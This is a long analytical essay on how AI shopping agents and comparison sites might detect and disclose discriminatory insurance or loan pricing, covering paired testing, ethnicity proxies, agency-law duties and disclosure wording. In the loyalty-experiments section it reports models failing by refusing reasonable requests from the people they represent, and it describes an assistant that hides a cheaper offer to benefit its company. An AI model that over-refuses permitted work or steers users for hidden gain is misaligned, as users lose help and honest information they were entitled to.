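Suppose a lender's model overcharged a user by 120 on 20 July 2026 and by the same amount two days later, after the regulation had changed. The change didn't make the loan any cheaper or the reason for the surcharge any better, so if the price wronged the user on the first date because of the harm it did, it also wronged them on the second.

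The CFPB's main argument is about what Congress wrote in the 1970s, and the agency told critics who warned of more discrimination that "policy cannot override the law". Someone could fully accept that argument and still think unintended disparities unjust. The CFPB also worries that lenders will start making decisions by race. That is a moral consideration, but it bears on how a lender should remove a disparity, not on whether an agent may ignore one.

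The first-step test also limits how far courts trace the effects of a wrong. Without some limit, a single discriminatory loan could lead to suits from much of a city. Moral responsibility doesn't need that limit. On the moral accounts of complicity discussed earlier, a person can be responsible for helping to cause a harm even if it also depends on someone else's free decision. So an agent that wins on causation in court may still be morally responsible, although perhaps not very responsible if it only relayed a price.

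A better argument for giving weight to the law is that people disagree in good faith about disparate impact, and a company whose assistant serves millions of users would be imposing its own view on lenders if it punished them for legal pricing. This is a reason to be cautious about blacklisting a lender over a disputed disparity, but a much weaker reason to hide the disparity from a user who would want to know. The argument is also weaker while two courts are considering whether the CFPB read the statute correctly, because Congress may never have made the choice that the company would be respecting.

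The change in the law may even give agents more to do. While lenders faced disparate impact claims, an agent could reasonably assume that a large lender had tested its models, because the lender's lawyers would have insisted. The consultancies that say they are losing work used to do that testing. As lenders cut back on it, an agent has less reason to assume that anyone has checked a regulated lender's prices, and an agent with thousands of quotes in its logs may be one of the few parties still able to check them.

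## Whether an agent can detect a disparity

Car insurance prices vary with the car, the address, the driver's age and the level of cover. To find out whether an insurer charges one ethnic group more, an agent has to separate the effect of ethnicity from the effects of these factors, and its records rarely include users' ethnicity. How hard this is depends largely on how many users the agent can compare.

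### One user or a million

In the opening example, the assistant sees quotes of 900, 950 and 1,010, none of which looks odd. Even if it were told that A charges drivers from the other ethnic group 780 on average, it couldn't conclude much, because quotes vary widely within any group. If quotes within a group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 (a measure of how far they typically lie from the average), about a third of the other group would also pay A 900 or more.

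The operator of an assistant or comparison site may hold enough quotes, sometimes millions, to average out such differences, but it usually doesn't know its users' ethnicity. In arrangements like Insurify's app in ChatGPT, the data needed for a check may be split between two companies. Insurify has the quotes, and OpenAI has the conversations, in which some users mention where their families come from. The companies could pool their records, but few people who ask for a car insurance quote would expect that.

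Price logs also omit cases where an insurer returned no quote. In the Italian audit of January 2024, Rondina and colleagues got a price for one product in every search but for another in only 3 per cent. If an insurer refuses to quote for most drivers in one group and treats the rest normally, its average prices will look fair. An operator therefore needs to log refusals too.

### Running a paired test

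An agent that can't find a comparable user can invent one. Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, describe paired tests as an important tool for both enforcing housing law and studying discrimination, whether the testers visit in person or write in. For insurance quotes, the steps are:

1. Write a set of complete driver profiles and choose one answer to vary, such as place of birth.
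2. Copy each profile and change only that answer.
3. Submit both versions to the same insurer, in random order, so that a price update doesn't always affect the same version.
4. Submit some profiles twice without changing anything, to measure how much prices move on their own.
5. Subtract one price from the other in each pair, and compare the differences with those from the unchanged profiles.

Rondina and colleagues shuffled the profiles within each batch and then the batches themselves, and collected about 700 quotes a day for two weeks. In 98 per cent of the unchanged pairs, the cheapest prices were within €5 of each other. Almost none of the pairs that compared someone born in Morocco with someone born in Milan came that close. The researchers also used a sign test, which counts how many differences go each way and ignores their size. If birthplace had no effect, the two counts should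 be roughly equal.

The comparison site blocked the researchers' software even though they kept changing its internet address, so they entered some of the searches by hand and tested fewer kinds of driver. An agent has more to lose from such testing than a university does, because an insurer that notices it can stop sending the agent quotes.

A paired test also works only if the tester can change the relevant answer on the form. This is possible for birthplace in Italy, where applicants enter it on the form, but the British and Irish tests of names couldn't have detected an effect that comes through the postcode.

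### Giving an insurer false answers

At least one set of answers in a paired test is false, and usually both are, because the driver doesn't exist. Researchers can argue that they never buy the policy, that the insurer loses almost nothing, and that an insurer warned about a test could behave differently during it. American courts have been fairly sympathetic to this kind of testing. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black tester sue a property company that had falsely told her it had no flats available, even though she never intended to rent one. In 2020 a federal court in Washington held that researchers don't commit a crime under the main computer-hacking law merely by breaking a website's terms to create fake profiles.

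AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* reports that a journalist used the Italian researchers' method to identify four of the insurers involved. One of them, Genertel, replied that it doesn't use place of birth, and objected that unreal data produces an unreal profile, for which "the parameters can value the price in a different way". Both drivers in a pair are invented, so this doesn't explain why one is quoted a higher price than the other. Invented details may still affect the price if the insurer looks drivers up in outside databases and finds no record. Italy's insurance regulator also uses invented profiles.

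Testing for a disparity is riskier when an assistant acts for a real person. If it requests a second quote in the user's name with a false birthplace, the insurer may keep both sets of answers. Insurers watch for customers who change their details until the price falls, so the user could face a higher price or a dispute over a later claim. The user may not know that the assistant gave a false answer, so an assistant shouldn't start such a test on its own initiative.

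An operator could test more honestly by requiring insurers that join its panel to allow testing, or by asking them for a test version of their rating engines that accepts profiles marked as invented. An insurer might make the test version less discriminatory than the real one, but the operator could check for this by running real users' details through both and comparing the quotes.

### How many quotes it takes

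Statisticians usually design a test to have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, and an 80 per cent chance of finding a gap of a given size when there is one. The second figure is called the test's power. For a comparison of two groups of different people, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ gap)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. To find a gap of 50 when quotes have a standard deviation of 300, the operator needs 2 × 7.85 × 36, or about 565 users per group.

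A paired test needs far fewer drivers, because both drivers in a pair have the same car, age and address. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 60, the number of pairs needed is 7.85 × (60 ÷ 50)², or about 12. The factor of 2 disappears because the test averages only one set of differences. A correction for very small samples raises the number of pairs to about 14.

| Comparison | Visible gap | Standard deviation | Needed |
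|---|---|---|---|
| Different users, correct ethnicity | 50 | 300 | 565 per group |
| Different users, one label in five wrong | 30 | 300 | 1,570 per group |
| A's quote minus B's for the same user | 50 | 100 | 63 per group |
| Paired test | 50 | 60 | 12 pairs |

The second row covers the case where the operator has guessed ethnicity and a fifth of the people in each labelled group belong to the other one. If the insurer charges group 1 an extra 50, the people labelled as group 1 pay an extra 40 on average and those labelled as group 0 pay an extra 10. The visible gap shrinks to 30, and the number of users needed to detect it almost triples.

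Comparison sites, unlike most researchers, get quotes from several insurers for the same person, and the third row uses this advantage. In the opening example, A is 50 cheaper than B for the user and 170 cheaper for the driver from the other group. The difference is A's surcharge of 120. Subtracting B's price removes much of the variation due to cars and driving records. The standard deviation of 100 is invented, but if it were right, 63 users per group would be enough. This comparison can't find a surcharge that A and B share, and it can mislead if A charges more than B for heavy traffic.

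Disparities are harder to detect by comparing different users when one group is small. If quotes have a standard deviation of 300 and the group labels are correct, an operator needs at least 283 quotes from the smaller group to detect a gap of 50, however many it has from the larger one. A local broker may never get that many from one insurer.

Large operators can detect disparities that don't come from discrimination. A site that tests 120 insurers at the 5 per cent level should expect about six false alarms even if none of them discriminates. It can set a stricter threshold, but to keep the chance of any false alarm to about 5 per cent, it would need nearly 1,400 users per group for each insurer instead of 565. With half a million users in each group, it would reliably find a gap of less than 2, which might come from a slight difference in the cars people drive.

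### Guessing ethnicity from a name and an address

To compare its logged quotes by ethnicity, an operator has to ask users or guess. American regulators guessed in car-loan cases such as Ally's. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* explains their method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the surname with the place of residence. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula as

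P(r|s,g) = P(r|s) × P(g|r) ÷ Σ P(r′|s) × P(g|r′)

P(r|s,g) is the probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r. P(r|s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g|r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. The sum runs over all groups, so the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose 30 per cent of people with the user's surname belong to group 1 and the rest to group 0. The user's postcode is home to 4 in every 10,000 members of group 1 and 1 in every 10,000 members of group 0. The probability that the user belongs to group 1 is 0.3 × 4 ÷ (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1), or 63 per cent. If the user moves to a postcode that is home to 1 in every 10,000 members of group 1 and 2 in every 10,000 members of group 0, the probability falls to 18 per cent.

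The formula assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This assumption can fail when relatives live near each other or when a category is broad, such as Asian American. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States and have a higher income.

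Xin and colleagues tested a version of BISG that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. They found that it labelled about 81 per cent correctly, so the example of one wrong label in five is realistic. But it labelled nearly a third of Black voters as White. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes an alternative to BISG, reports an error rate of 15.1 per cent for Florida voters and notes that BISG often labels minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as White.

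Errors in guessing people's race can make a racial gap look smaller or larger than it is. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024) found that such errors reduced the measured racial gap in approvals of small-business loans by 43 per cent. Xin and colleagues compared average car insurance premiums for a standard driver in North Carolina, and found that Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters' when they used stated race, but $3.42 higher when they used guessed race.

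The earlier example with two postcodes helps explain why the error can go either way. Group 1 makes up 80 per cent of P and 20 per cent of Q, and the site has only drivers' addresses. It can assign each driver to the more likely group for their postcode, so that all drivers in P count as group 1. Or it can use the probabilities and count each driver in P as 80 per cent group 1 and 20 per cent group 0.

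| How the insurer prices | Real gap | Gap using likelier labels | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 in P, 440 in Q | 72 | 120 | 72 |
| An extra 50 for group 1 in both postcodes | 50 | 30 | 18 |

In both rows, one label in five is wrong. In the first row, the labels and the price both depend on the postcode, which exaggerates the gap. The North Carolina data resembles this case, because premiums for a standard driver could differ by race only through postcode, age and sex. In the second row, the insurer bases the price on ethnicity itself, and both methods miss much of the gap. They would also miss part of it if the insurer used credit histories that differed between the groups within each postcode. The site doesn't know which row describes its situation, so it can't tell whether to correct the result upwards or downwards.

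McCartan and colleagues found the same kind of shrinkage in party registration. The gap between Black and White voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular method estimated it at 24.1. Collecting more data doesn't remove this error. Their own method, BIRDiE, estimated the gap at 48.5. It assumes that surnames don't affect the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other known characteristics. This assumption seems reasonable for car insurers that ignore names, but it fails if an insurer penalises foreign-sounding ones.

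Guessing users' ethnicity intrudes on their privacy even when the guesses are right. A site that labels its users creates a list of their probable ethnicities, which someone could use to discriminate against them deliberately. Users who only wanted a quote may object, and European law specially restricts the use of data that reveals ethnic origin. The site can reduce the risk by calculating group averages and deleting the individual labels. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) addresses the same problem, and notes criticism that the standard categories are too broad to show how some groups fare.

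A trusted third party could also hold people's stated ethnicity, match it to the quotes and return only totals. Xin and colleagues suggest this may be more reliable than guessing ethnicity. A site could also ask users to volunteer their ethnicity for testing. Some would refuse, and those who agreed might not be typical, but the site wouldn't have to guess people's ethnicity without their knowledge.

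### Chance, and bias the agent adds

An agent that ranks or recommends insurers may introduce bias of its own. An operator can check for this by running its own software on invented users, which deceives no one. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to four language models, three from Anthropic and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The models made 7,909 decisions about invented job applicants, borrowers and patients. Each profile came in six versions that differed only in the name, which suggested a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman.

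In an early draft, the researchers compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the gap between two runs of an identical profile. The first gap was about 2.4 times the second, which they read as a substantial disparity. They later proved that most of this ratio would have appeared even if the names had no effect.

The same thing happens with fair dice. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1, because six rolls offer more chances of an extreme result. For k independent scores with cumulative distribution F, the expected difference between the highest and lowest is

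E(R_k) = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

For scores that follow a bell curve, the average gap between the highest and lowest is 2.534 standard deviations among six scores and 1.128 between two, so the gap is about 2.25 times as large with six scores even without bias.

A comparison site could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it has 565 users in each of six ethnic groups, quotes have a standard deviation of 300, and the insurer treats everyone alike. The highest and lowest group averages will still typically differ by about 32 by chance. The site should compare any gap it finds between those two averages with this 32, not with the 14 it would expect if there were only two groups.

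Morla and colleagues corrected their comparison and added a second test. They shuffled the group labels within each set of six thousands of times and counted how often the group averages were as far apart as in the real data. Of 34 combinations of model, task and instructions, four still showed an effect, all in hiring. The effects were small, between 0.16 and 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated runs, and the highest and lowest groups differed by at most 2.7 points out of 100. In all four, names suggesting White men scored lowest, the opposite of what such studies usually find.

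None of the lending results remained statistically significant after the correction. For the main model, the test had a 92 per cent chance of finding an effect of 0.8 standard deviations in lending but only a 48 per cent chance of finding one of 0.5. The result is therefore good evidence against a large bias but little evidence either way about a moderate one. The names also suggest class, and the Hispanic names suggest foreign birth, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of race.

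These models decided on applications rather than choosing between insurers, so the study doesn't measure whether an assistant steers some users towards worse policies. An operator could adapt the method by giving its assistant the same three quotes for users with different names and comparing its recommendations. A full run of the benchmark cost about $2.20 on one of the Anthropic models, so cost is not a good reason to skip such a test. Morla and colleagues warn that passing their test doesn't show that a system is fit for use.

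### Cheaper ways to test a system from outside

Testing an insurer's prices may be much harder, because every quote requires a request to someone else's system. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the number of requests by choosing each batch based on the answers so far. The method trains two small models that fit all of those answers, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. It then sends the system the cases where the two models' predictions differ most, and repeats the process until both models give nearly the same gap.

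The researchers tested the method on a hate speech detector they had deliberately biased. The method took 144 queries to estimate the gap in accuracy to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced across groups. On a commercial language model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies, it took 340 queries compared with 1,748. The difference was smaller for a rougher estimate, to within 0.05, which took 148 queries compared with 212.

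A comparison site couldn't use the method as it stands. The method requires each person's group, the correct answer in each case (for insurance, something like the driver's actual claims), and a lot of computing power. But the basic idea would suit a paired test. If the first quotes show that birthplace matters for young drivers but hardly at all for others, the operator could use its remaining requests to test the ages in between.

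*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that, for its version of the problem, an audit needs a minimum number of queries, however well they are chosen. An insurer might also change its prices after passing a test. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) introduced methods meant to remain valid even if a company alters its model after the audit, but an operator with a steady flow of quotes can more simply test again the next month.

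### What a gap leaves unexplained

In the 1990s, researchers from the Urban Institute, an American think tank, had testers phone insurance agents in Phoenix and New York about matched homes in minority and white neighbourhoods. Galster, Wissoker and Zimmermann (2001), in *Testing for Discrimination in Home Insurance*, reported that quotes in Hispanic parts of Phoenix were 12 per cent higher. But the gap matched the difference in state-approved prices between rating territories, the areas insurers use to set premiums. The agents seem to have relayed those prices faithfully.

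In their original report to the US housing department, Galster, Smith and colleagues (1998) accepted that whoever drew the territories might have discriminated, but they couldn't test that. An AI assistant that found a 12 per cent gap today would likewise know that homes in one area cost more to insure than similar homes in another, but not whether claims were higher there or who had drawn the boundary and why.

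A paired test identifies one cause, since the answer the tester changed must have moved the price. It doesn't show why the insurer uses that answer. Logged quotes show even less, and the result depends on what the operator holds constant. If the operator compares only drivers in the same postcode, the gap of 72 in the two-postcode example disappears. If the operator compares all drivers, the gap remains, but the comparison also counts any difference due to traffic.

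Abootalebi et al. and Côté et al. could separate such effects because they had claims data, but an agent has only prices. It can find a price gap, but it can't show that proxy discrimination caused the gap, let alone that the insurer has no good justification for it.

The agent can ask insurer A why its quotes are 8 per cent higher for people the agent believes belong to this group, when its competitors' quotes aren't. That question is specific enough for A's actuaries to investigate with their own data. The operator would learn more from A's answer, or its refusal to answer, than from another month of quotes.

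### Who can reasonably be asked to monitor

An assistant that serves one person can't be expected to detect a disparity in an insurer's prices, because it would need quotes from hundreds of other users or a series of false applications. It can reasonably be asked to keep an accurate record of what each insurer quoted and to pass on complaints to its operator.

A large comparison site can do much more at little cost. It already has the quotes, and it can compare insurers' prices for the same user without making false statements. It could check its biggest insurers a few times a year, record refusals and test whether its own rankings change with the user's name. A small broker has too few quotes for this, but brokers could pool theirs through a trade body. A company that supplies only the chatbot and never sees most of the prices can test how its model describes and recommends policies, but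 it has to rely on the site for the other checks.

Only insurers have both the formula and the claims, so they should be the ones to explain a gap. Côté and colleagues cite a survey in which American regulators broadly agreed that insurers should test their models for proxies. According to Xin and colleagues, Colorado's draft testing rules and New York's guidance both allow ethnicity to be inferred where insurers don't have it. They think the results should serve as a "diagnostic tool" and not as a final measure of discrimination. A regulator can also order several insurers to hand over comparable data, which an agent can't do.

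Experience in lending suggests that self-monitoring won't be enough. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people who work in or around fair lending, found that lenders' methods of testing for discrimination vary widely and that lenders have tested mainly because regulators examine them. Comparison sites also have a financial reason not to look for disparities, since a site that finds one at one of its best-paying insurers may have to give up the commission. If sites had a duty to monitor, someone outside the site would therefore need to check that they were doing it.

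## What the agent owes the user it acts for

An agent that finds signs of a surcharge has to decide what to tell the user. Even if A alone is to blame for the price, the user may have a separate complaint against the agent for keeping quiet about what it knew of A.

### Loyalty, care and information

The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the standard summary of American agency law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, wrote it to sum up what courts had decided. It isn't a statute, but courts often follow it. The institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) calls the person for whom an agent acts the principal, which here means the user. The relationship begins when the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

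*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) lists the duties that follow, including care and passing on information. The table applies the main ones to an agent with quotes from A, B and C.

| Duty | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Acting for the user's benefit throughout the task | Not listing C first because C pays more |
| Confidentiality | Not using the user's private information for anyone else's purposes | Not giving A a spending history to win its favour |
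| Care | The competence normal for such agents | Comparing policies with the same cover |
| Obedience | Following the user's lawful instructions | Asking the insurers the user named |
| Information | Making a reasonable effort to pass on relevant facts | Possibly telling the user about A's pricing |

The last duty matters most here. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the Restatement, which requires an agent to pass on facts it knows or should know if it knows the principal "would wish to have the facts" or if they are material to the agent's duties. The duty doesn't apply where passing on a fact would breach a superior duty to someone else. A comparison site therefore couldn't show this user another customer's quote of 780, but it could describe a pattern across many customers.

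Software can't agree to anything in the legal sense. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, also point out that the law disciplines human agents with financial and criminal penalties, which don't deter a program. As with complicity, any duty would fall on the company behind the assistant, whose terms of service may deny that it acts for the user. *Governing AI Agents* adds that nobody yet has a reliable way to establish what an AI agent "knows". This is less of a problem for insurance quotes, because the operator's records show what the agent had found out about A.

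### Insurance brokers owe less

Courts usually require less of insurance brokers than the Restatement might suggest. In *Murphy v. Kuhn* (1997), New York's highest court held that a broker must, within a reasonable time, either obtain the cover a client asks for or say that it can't, but has no general duty to advise. The court left room for exceptions where the client pays separately for advice, relies on the broker's expertise about a question of cover, or has dealt with the broker for so long that any sensible broker would realise the client depended on its advice.

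By that standard, a broker asked for the cheapest policy has done its job once it finds A's. An assistant that has handled someone's finances for years comes closer to fitting the third exception, especially if the user pays a subscription. But the exceptions were developed for clients who had bought too little cover, and they would not easily extend to clients charged an unfair price.

The court reasoned in part that clients know their own assets and needs better than a broker does. That makes sense in disputes about how much cover to buy. When a price is discriminatory, however, the intermediary may know more than the user, because the user cannot discover the 780 and a large comparison site might.

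British brokers generally act for the customer, and since July 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This is closer to a duty to speak, although the rule doesn't specifically require brokers to warn customers about another firm's pricing.

### When the insurer pays the agent

Under the Restatement, an agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with its work for the principal. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 and keeps the difference. A commission from an insurer would break the same rule unless the user consented. Consent counts only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses the facts that would reasonably affect the user's judgement. Consent can cover a whole type of transaction, so one clear notice at the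 start may be enough.

In *People v. Wells Fargo Insurance Services* (2011), New York's highest court held that a broker had no common-law duty to tell customers about incentive payments from insurers. But the state's insurance regulator had already introduced a rule requiring some disclosure of how insurers pay brokers.

Suppose all three insurers pay the agent a 10 per cent commission. The agent earns 90 if the user buys from A, 95 from B and 101 from C. This gives it a reason to warn the user about A even if the evidence is poor, since a user who switches to B pays 50 more and the agent gains 5. If A paid 15 per cent instead, the agent would earn 135 from A and have a reason to say nothing. Whether or not the agent warns them, users need to know about the commission to judge how far to trust it.

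Riedl and Desai call this the "agentic loyalty problem". In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500, and the assistant finds it at $425 and $450. It picks the $450 offer because the company behind the assistant has a deal with that seller, and the user never learns of the cheaper one. They argue that training models to be helpful, honest and harmless doesn't address this problem, because it leaves out the company that stands between the assistant and the user.

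An app that sells only one insurer's policies is in a different position, because it acts for the insurer. Nobody should expect Liberty Mutual's app to recommend a rival. But its users are entitled to know that it acts for Liberty Mutual, and they shouldn't assume the company's pricing has no problems just because the app doesn't mention any.

### The withdrawn federal circular on steering

The US consumer bureau (CFPB) once addressed this conflict for loans and credit cards. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024) advised enforcers that a comparison tool can break the law by steering people towards the companies that pay it most. That law, a 2010 federal statute, bans "abusive" practices, including taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer who reasonably relies on a firm to act in their interests.

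People can reasonably rely on a tool that offers to match them with the "best" product, or on a chatbot that asks what they want and then recommends a product. The bureau's examples included a site that routinely matches borrowers with whichever lender pays the highest fee per application. Another site is paid by a lender only if it generates 1,000 applications in 14 days, and it pushes people towards that lender on day 13. A third uses bidding to decide which offers to show people with certain demographic characteristics. This could discriminate even if every lender's prices were fair. The bureau was less concerned about tools that take commissions but ignore them when ranking products.

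The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew the circular that May, along with other guidance. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) noted that the withdrawals were not necessarily final, because the bureau was still reviewing its guidance. The withdrawal matters less in practice than it might seem, because the circular never created legal duties of its own and the ban on abusive practices remains in the statute, which state attorneys general can also enforce. The circular would have done little for the driver in the example anyway, because the statute largely excludes the business of insurance.

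### Whether the user is owed the finding

Suppose a comparison site has found that insurer A's quotes are about 8 per cent higher for people the site believes share this user's ethnicity, while competitors' quotes show no such gap. The site has asked A why and received no explanation.

A site's operator could argue against telling the user about the finding because the user wanted a cheap policy and A's is still the cheapest. Telling the user wouldn't change the ranking, and it might leave them with a grievance and no better option.

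This overlooks other things the user might do with the information. Some people would gladly pay another 50 to avoid A, and a site that stays silent makes that decision for them. Others would buy from A but check their credit report for errors, complain to a regulator, or shop around again next year instead of letting the policy renew. The site can't know in advance whether the user in the example would do any of these things, and most people would probably be angry to learn later that it had withheld the information.

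The agent's duty to tell the user about discrimination depends on how specific the evidence is. A study showing that some insurers in the market discriminate doesn't help anyone choose between insurers A, B and C, so the agent need only mention it to users who ask how prices work. Evidence about A's own quotes can affect the choice, so the agent should mention it unless the gap is trivial or the evidence is too weak to support a useful statement.

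A direct question creates a stronger duty. If the user asks whether A's price is fair and the site replies that A is "very competitive", the reply is true but misleading. The site should at least say that it has found an unexplained pattern.

Users can also decline to be told, which the Restatement allows. This choice matters most when an assistant has standing permission to buy, because the user may never see the quote. Such an assistant could ask at the outset whether the user wants to hear about concerns that a quote is discriminatory before it pays.

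### Three versions of the warning

The comparison site could put this beside the three quotes:

> A's quote is the cheapest of the three. When we compared insurers' prices for the same drivers, A's were about 8 per cent higher for some ethnic groups. We estimated the drivers' ethnicity. A hasn't explained the difference, and we don't know the reason for it or whether it affects your quote. You can ask A what information it used. We earn 10 per cent of the price of any policy you buy here.

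The notice gives the price ranking first, because a warning could easily make people think A is a bad deal. It leaves out which ethnic group the site has assigned the user to, since that guess may be wrong and few people would welcome it. Users should be able to ask which groups the finding concerns.

A bolder version would be:

> Warning: A is charging you 120 extra because of your ethnicity.

In the invented example this is true, but the site knows only an average difference between groups. If it sent the same message to everyone in the group, the message would be false about some people's quotes. The message also suggests that the user could save 120 by leaving A, when leaving would cost at least 50.

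A cautious lawyer might prefer this:

> Prices may reflect a range of factors, some of which may not relate to your individual risk.

The sentence is accurate, but the site could put it beside B's and C's quotes too, so the user learns nothing about A from it. It mainly lets the site claim later that it disclosed the problem.

An assistant that serves one person and has no comparison data can't honestly write the first notice. If it knows that A uses a credit-based score, it can say so and explain that such scores can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to driving. It should add that it has no evidence about A in particular.

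### Whether warnings do more harm than good

Even an accurate disclosure can lead people to worse choices. In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004), James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo of the FTC showed more than 500 recent mortgage customers pairs of hypothetical loans, some with a notice of what the broker would earn. The notices made people more likely to misjudge which loan was cheaper and to choose the more expensive one, because they drew attention to the broker's pay rather than the loan's total cost.

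A notice about A could do the same. If 1,000 users saw it and 200 switched to B because they wrongly thought they would save money, they would pay 10,000 more in total. Some users might buy no cover at all, and would then be driving illegally and at risk of a ruinous claim.

Frequent warnings would also often be wrong. If 6 insurers on a panel of 120 discriminate, and a test catches 5 of them but also flags 6 insurers that don't, more than half the warnings will be false. Users who see a warning on every search will soon stop reading even the accurate ones.

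These are good reasons to warn rarely and to repeat a test before relying on it, but much weaker reasons never to warn, because the site can find out how people react. It could show different wordings to different users and check whether they can still say which policy is cheapest. If many can't, the wording has failed. Users who understand the notice and pay 50 more anyway have made the kind of choice it was meant to allow.

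The people who run a site should be wary of accepting this objection too readily, since silence also protects their relationship with A. They should claim that users can't cope with the information only if they have tested it.

### What AI developers' rules require

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from them. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the document says Claude should give people "real information based on our specific situation" instead of advice shaped by fear of liability.

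The version published in January 2026 lets operators restrict what Claude does for users but not use Claude against them. Claude should refuse to help with illegal action against users, including illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics. It should also volunteer relevant information by default, although an operator's legitimate business reasons can outweigh this.

If insurer A ran its own assistant on Claude and told it to discourage applicants of one ethnicity, the rule on discrimination would plainly apply. That rule fits the comparison site less well, because A gives the assistant no instructions there and the site only relays A's price, so the rule on volunteering information is more relevant. The site's business interest in not criticising a partner looks like a poor reason to keep a user from learning something that affects their money.

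OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. Under the 2025 versions, the model should not, by default, deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. It should also not favour or disfavour demographic groups in its own judgements, or pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. As with Anthropic's rules, the clauses on discrimination mainly cover the assistant's own conduct, and the assistant has to judge whether another company's pricing is material to the user.

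Published rules are also only intentions. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution.

### Experiments on loyalty

Two groups of researchers tested in 2026 whether language models protect the people they represent. Huang and colleagues, whose tests on rent and financial advice came up earlier, built a set of 10,298 invented cases covering 42 kinds of situation. In some, the model has to deal with another party without giving away private facts that the other party could exploit. A second model, which hasn't seen those facts, tries to work them out from the reply. The leakage score is

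L = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the seriousness of each fact, from 1 to 3, and sᵢ is how fully the reply gives it away, from 0 to 1. Suppose a driver's private facts are their maximum budget (weight 3), an urgent deadline (2) and a dislike of phone calls (1). A reply that reveals the deadline and hints at the budget, with a score of 0.33, leaks (3 × 0.33 + 2 × 1 + 0) ÷ 6, or about half.

In the other cases, the model reads a mixture of sound evidence and manipulation, such as fabricated endorsements, and then chooses between options. Its choice counts as correct if the sound evidence supports it.

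| Model | Leakage | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after loyalty training | 6% | 71% |

When prompted to reason about loyalty, GPT-5.5 leaked a little less but made slightly worse choices, while Claude leaked slightly more. Training worked better for the small models. Huang and colleagues rewarded them for completing the task and penalised them for what the other side could infer.

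Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models in longer conversations. In one case, the model is selling a used car for an owner who has told it to keep their $12,000 minimum secret, and a buyer presses for the lowest price. A model fails if it reveals the secret, but also if it refuses a reasonable request from the person it represents. On 36 core cases, each with three sets of instructions, nine models failed in less than 20 per cent of trials. Three failed far more often, including GPT-5, which failed in 71 per cent.

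Those three seldom leaked anything and mostly failed by refusing to help the person they were supposed to represent. Instructions to treat the other party as an untrustworthy stranger tended to make this worse. In a separate set of 12 cases, the simple step of labeling each message with its sender cut the number in which the model mistakenly refused its own side from 9 to 3. But none of the prompts or training methods that Li and Shi tried achieved both low leakage and few refusals.

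An insurance assistant would make the equivalent mistake if it refused to discuss A's pricing because ethnicity is a sensitive subject. The user would not get the information they had asked for, and the refusal could look like caution.

Neither experiment tests whether an assistant reports a discriminatory price or resists a commission. Huang and colleagues also excluded facts that people are legally obliged to disclose, which limits how far their results apply to insurance forms. An assistant that hid a driver's accidents from A would score well on leakage but could leave the driver without valid cover. In both studies a language model plays the other party, and Li and Shi note that a determined human might be harder to resist. The results do show that a capable model isn't necessarily loyal, so an operator that promises loyalty should test for it.

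### Where loyalty stops

Suppose the user reads the notice, buys from insurer A and asks the agent to drop the subject. The agent has done what it owed this user. But insurer A still charges the next driver in the same group too much, and that driver may use another agent or none.

Loyalty to one user can even count against helping others. If the driver who was quoted 780 had their own agent, it would owe them the best price it could find, and 780 is a good one. A complaint that led A to charge everyone 840 would cost that driver 60 more a year, so an agent that considered only its own user would have a reason to keep quiet about A's pricing.

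A comparison site may serve both drivers, so it can't decide what to do by being loyal to one of them. It can tell each driver what it knows and give neither a worse list for the other's benefit. Whether it should also act against A depends on what it owes people other than the user it is serving, including those who never use the site.

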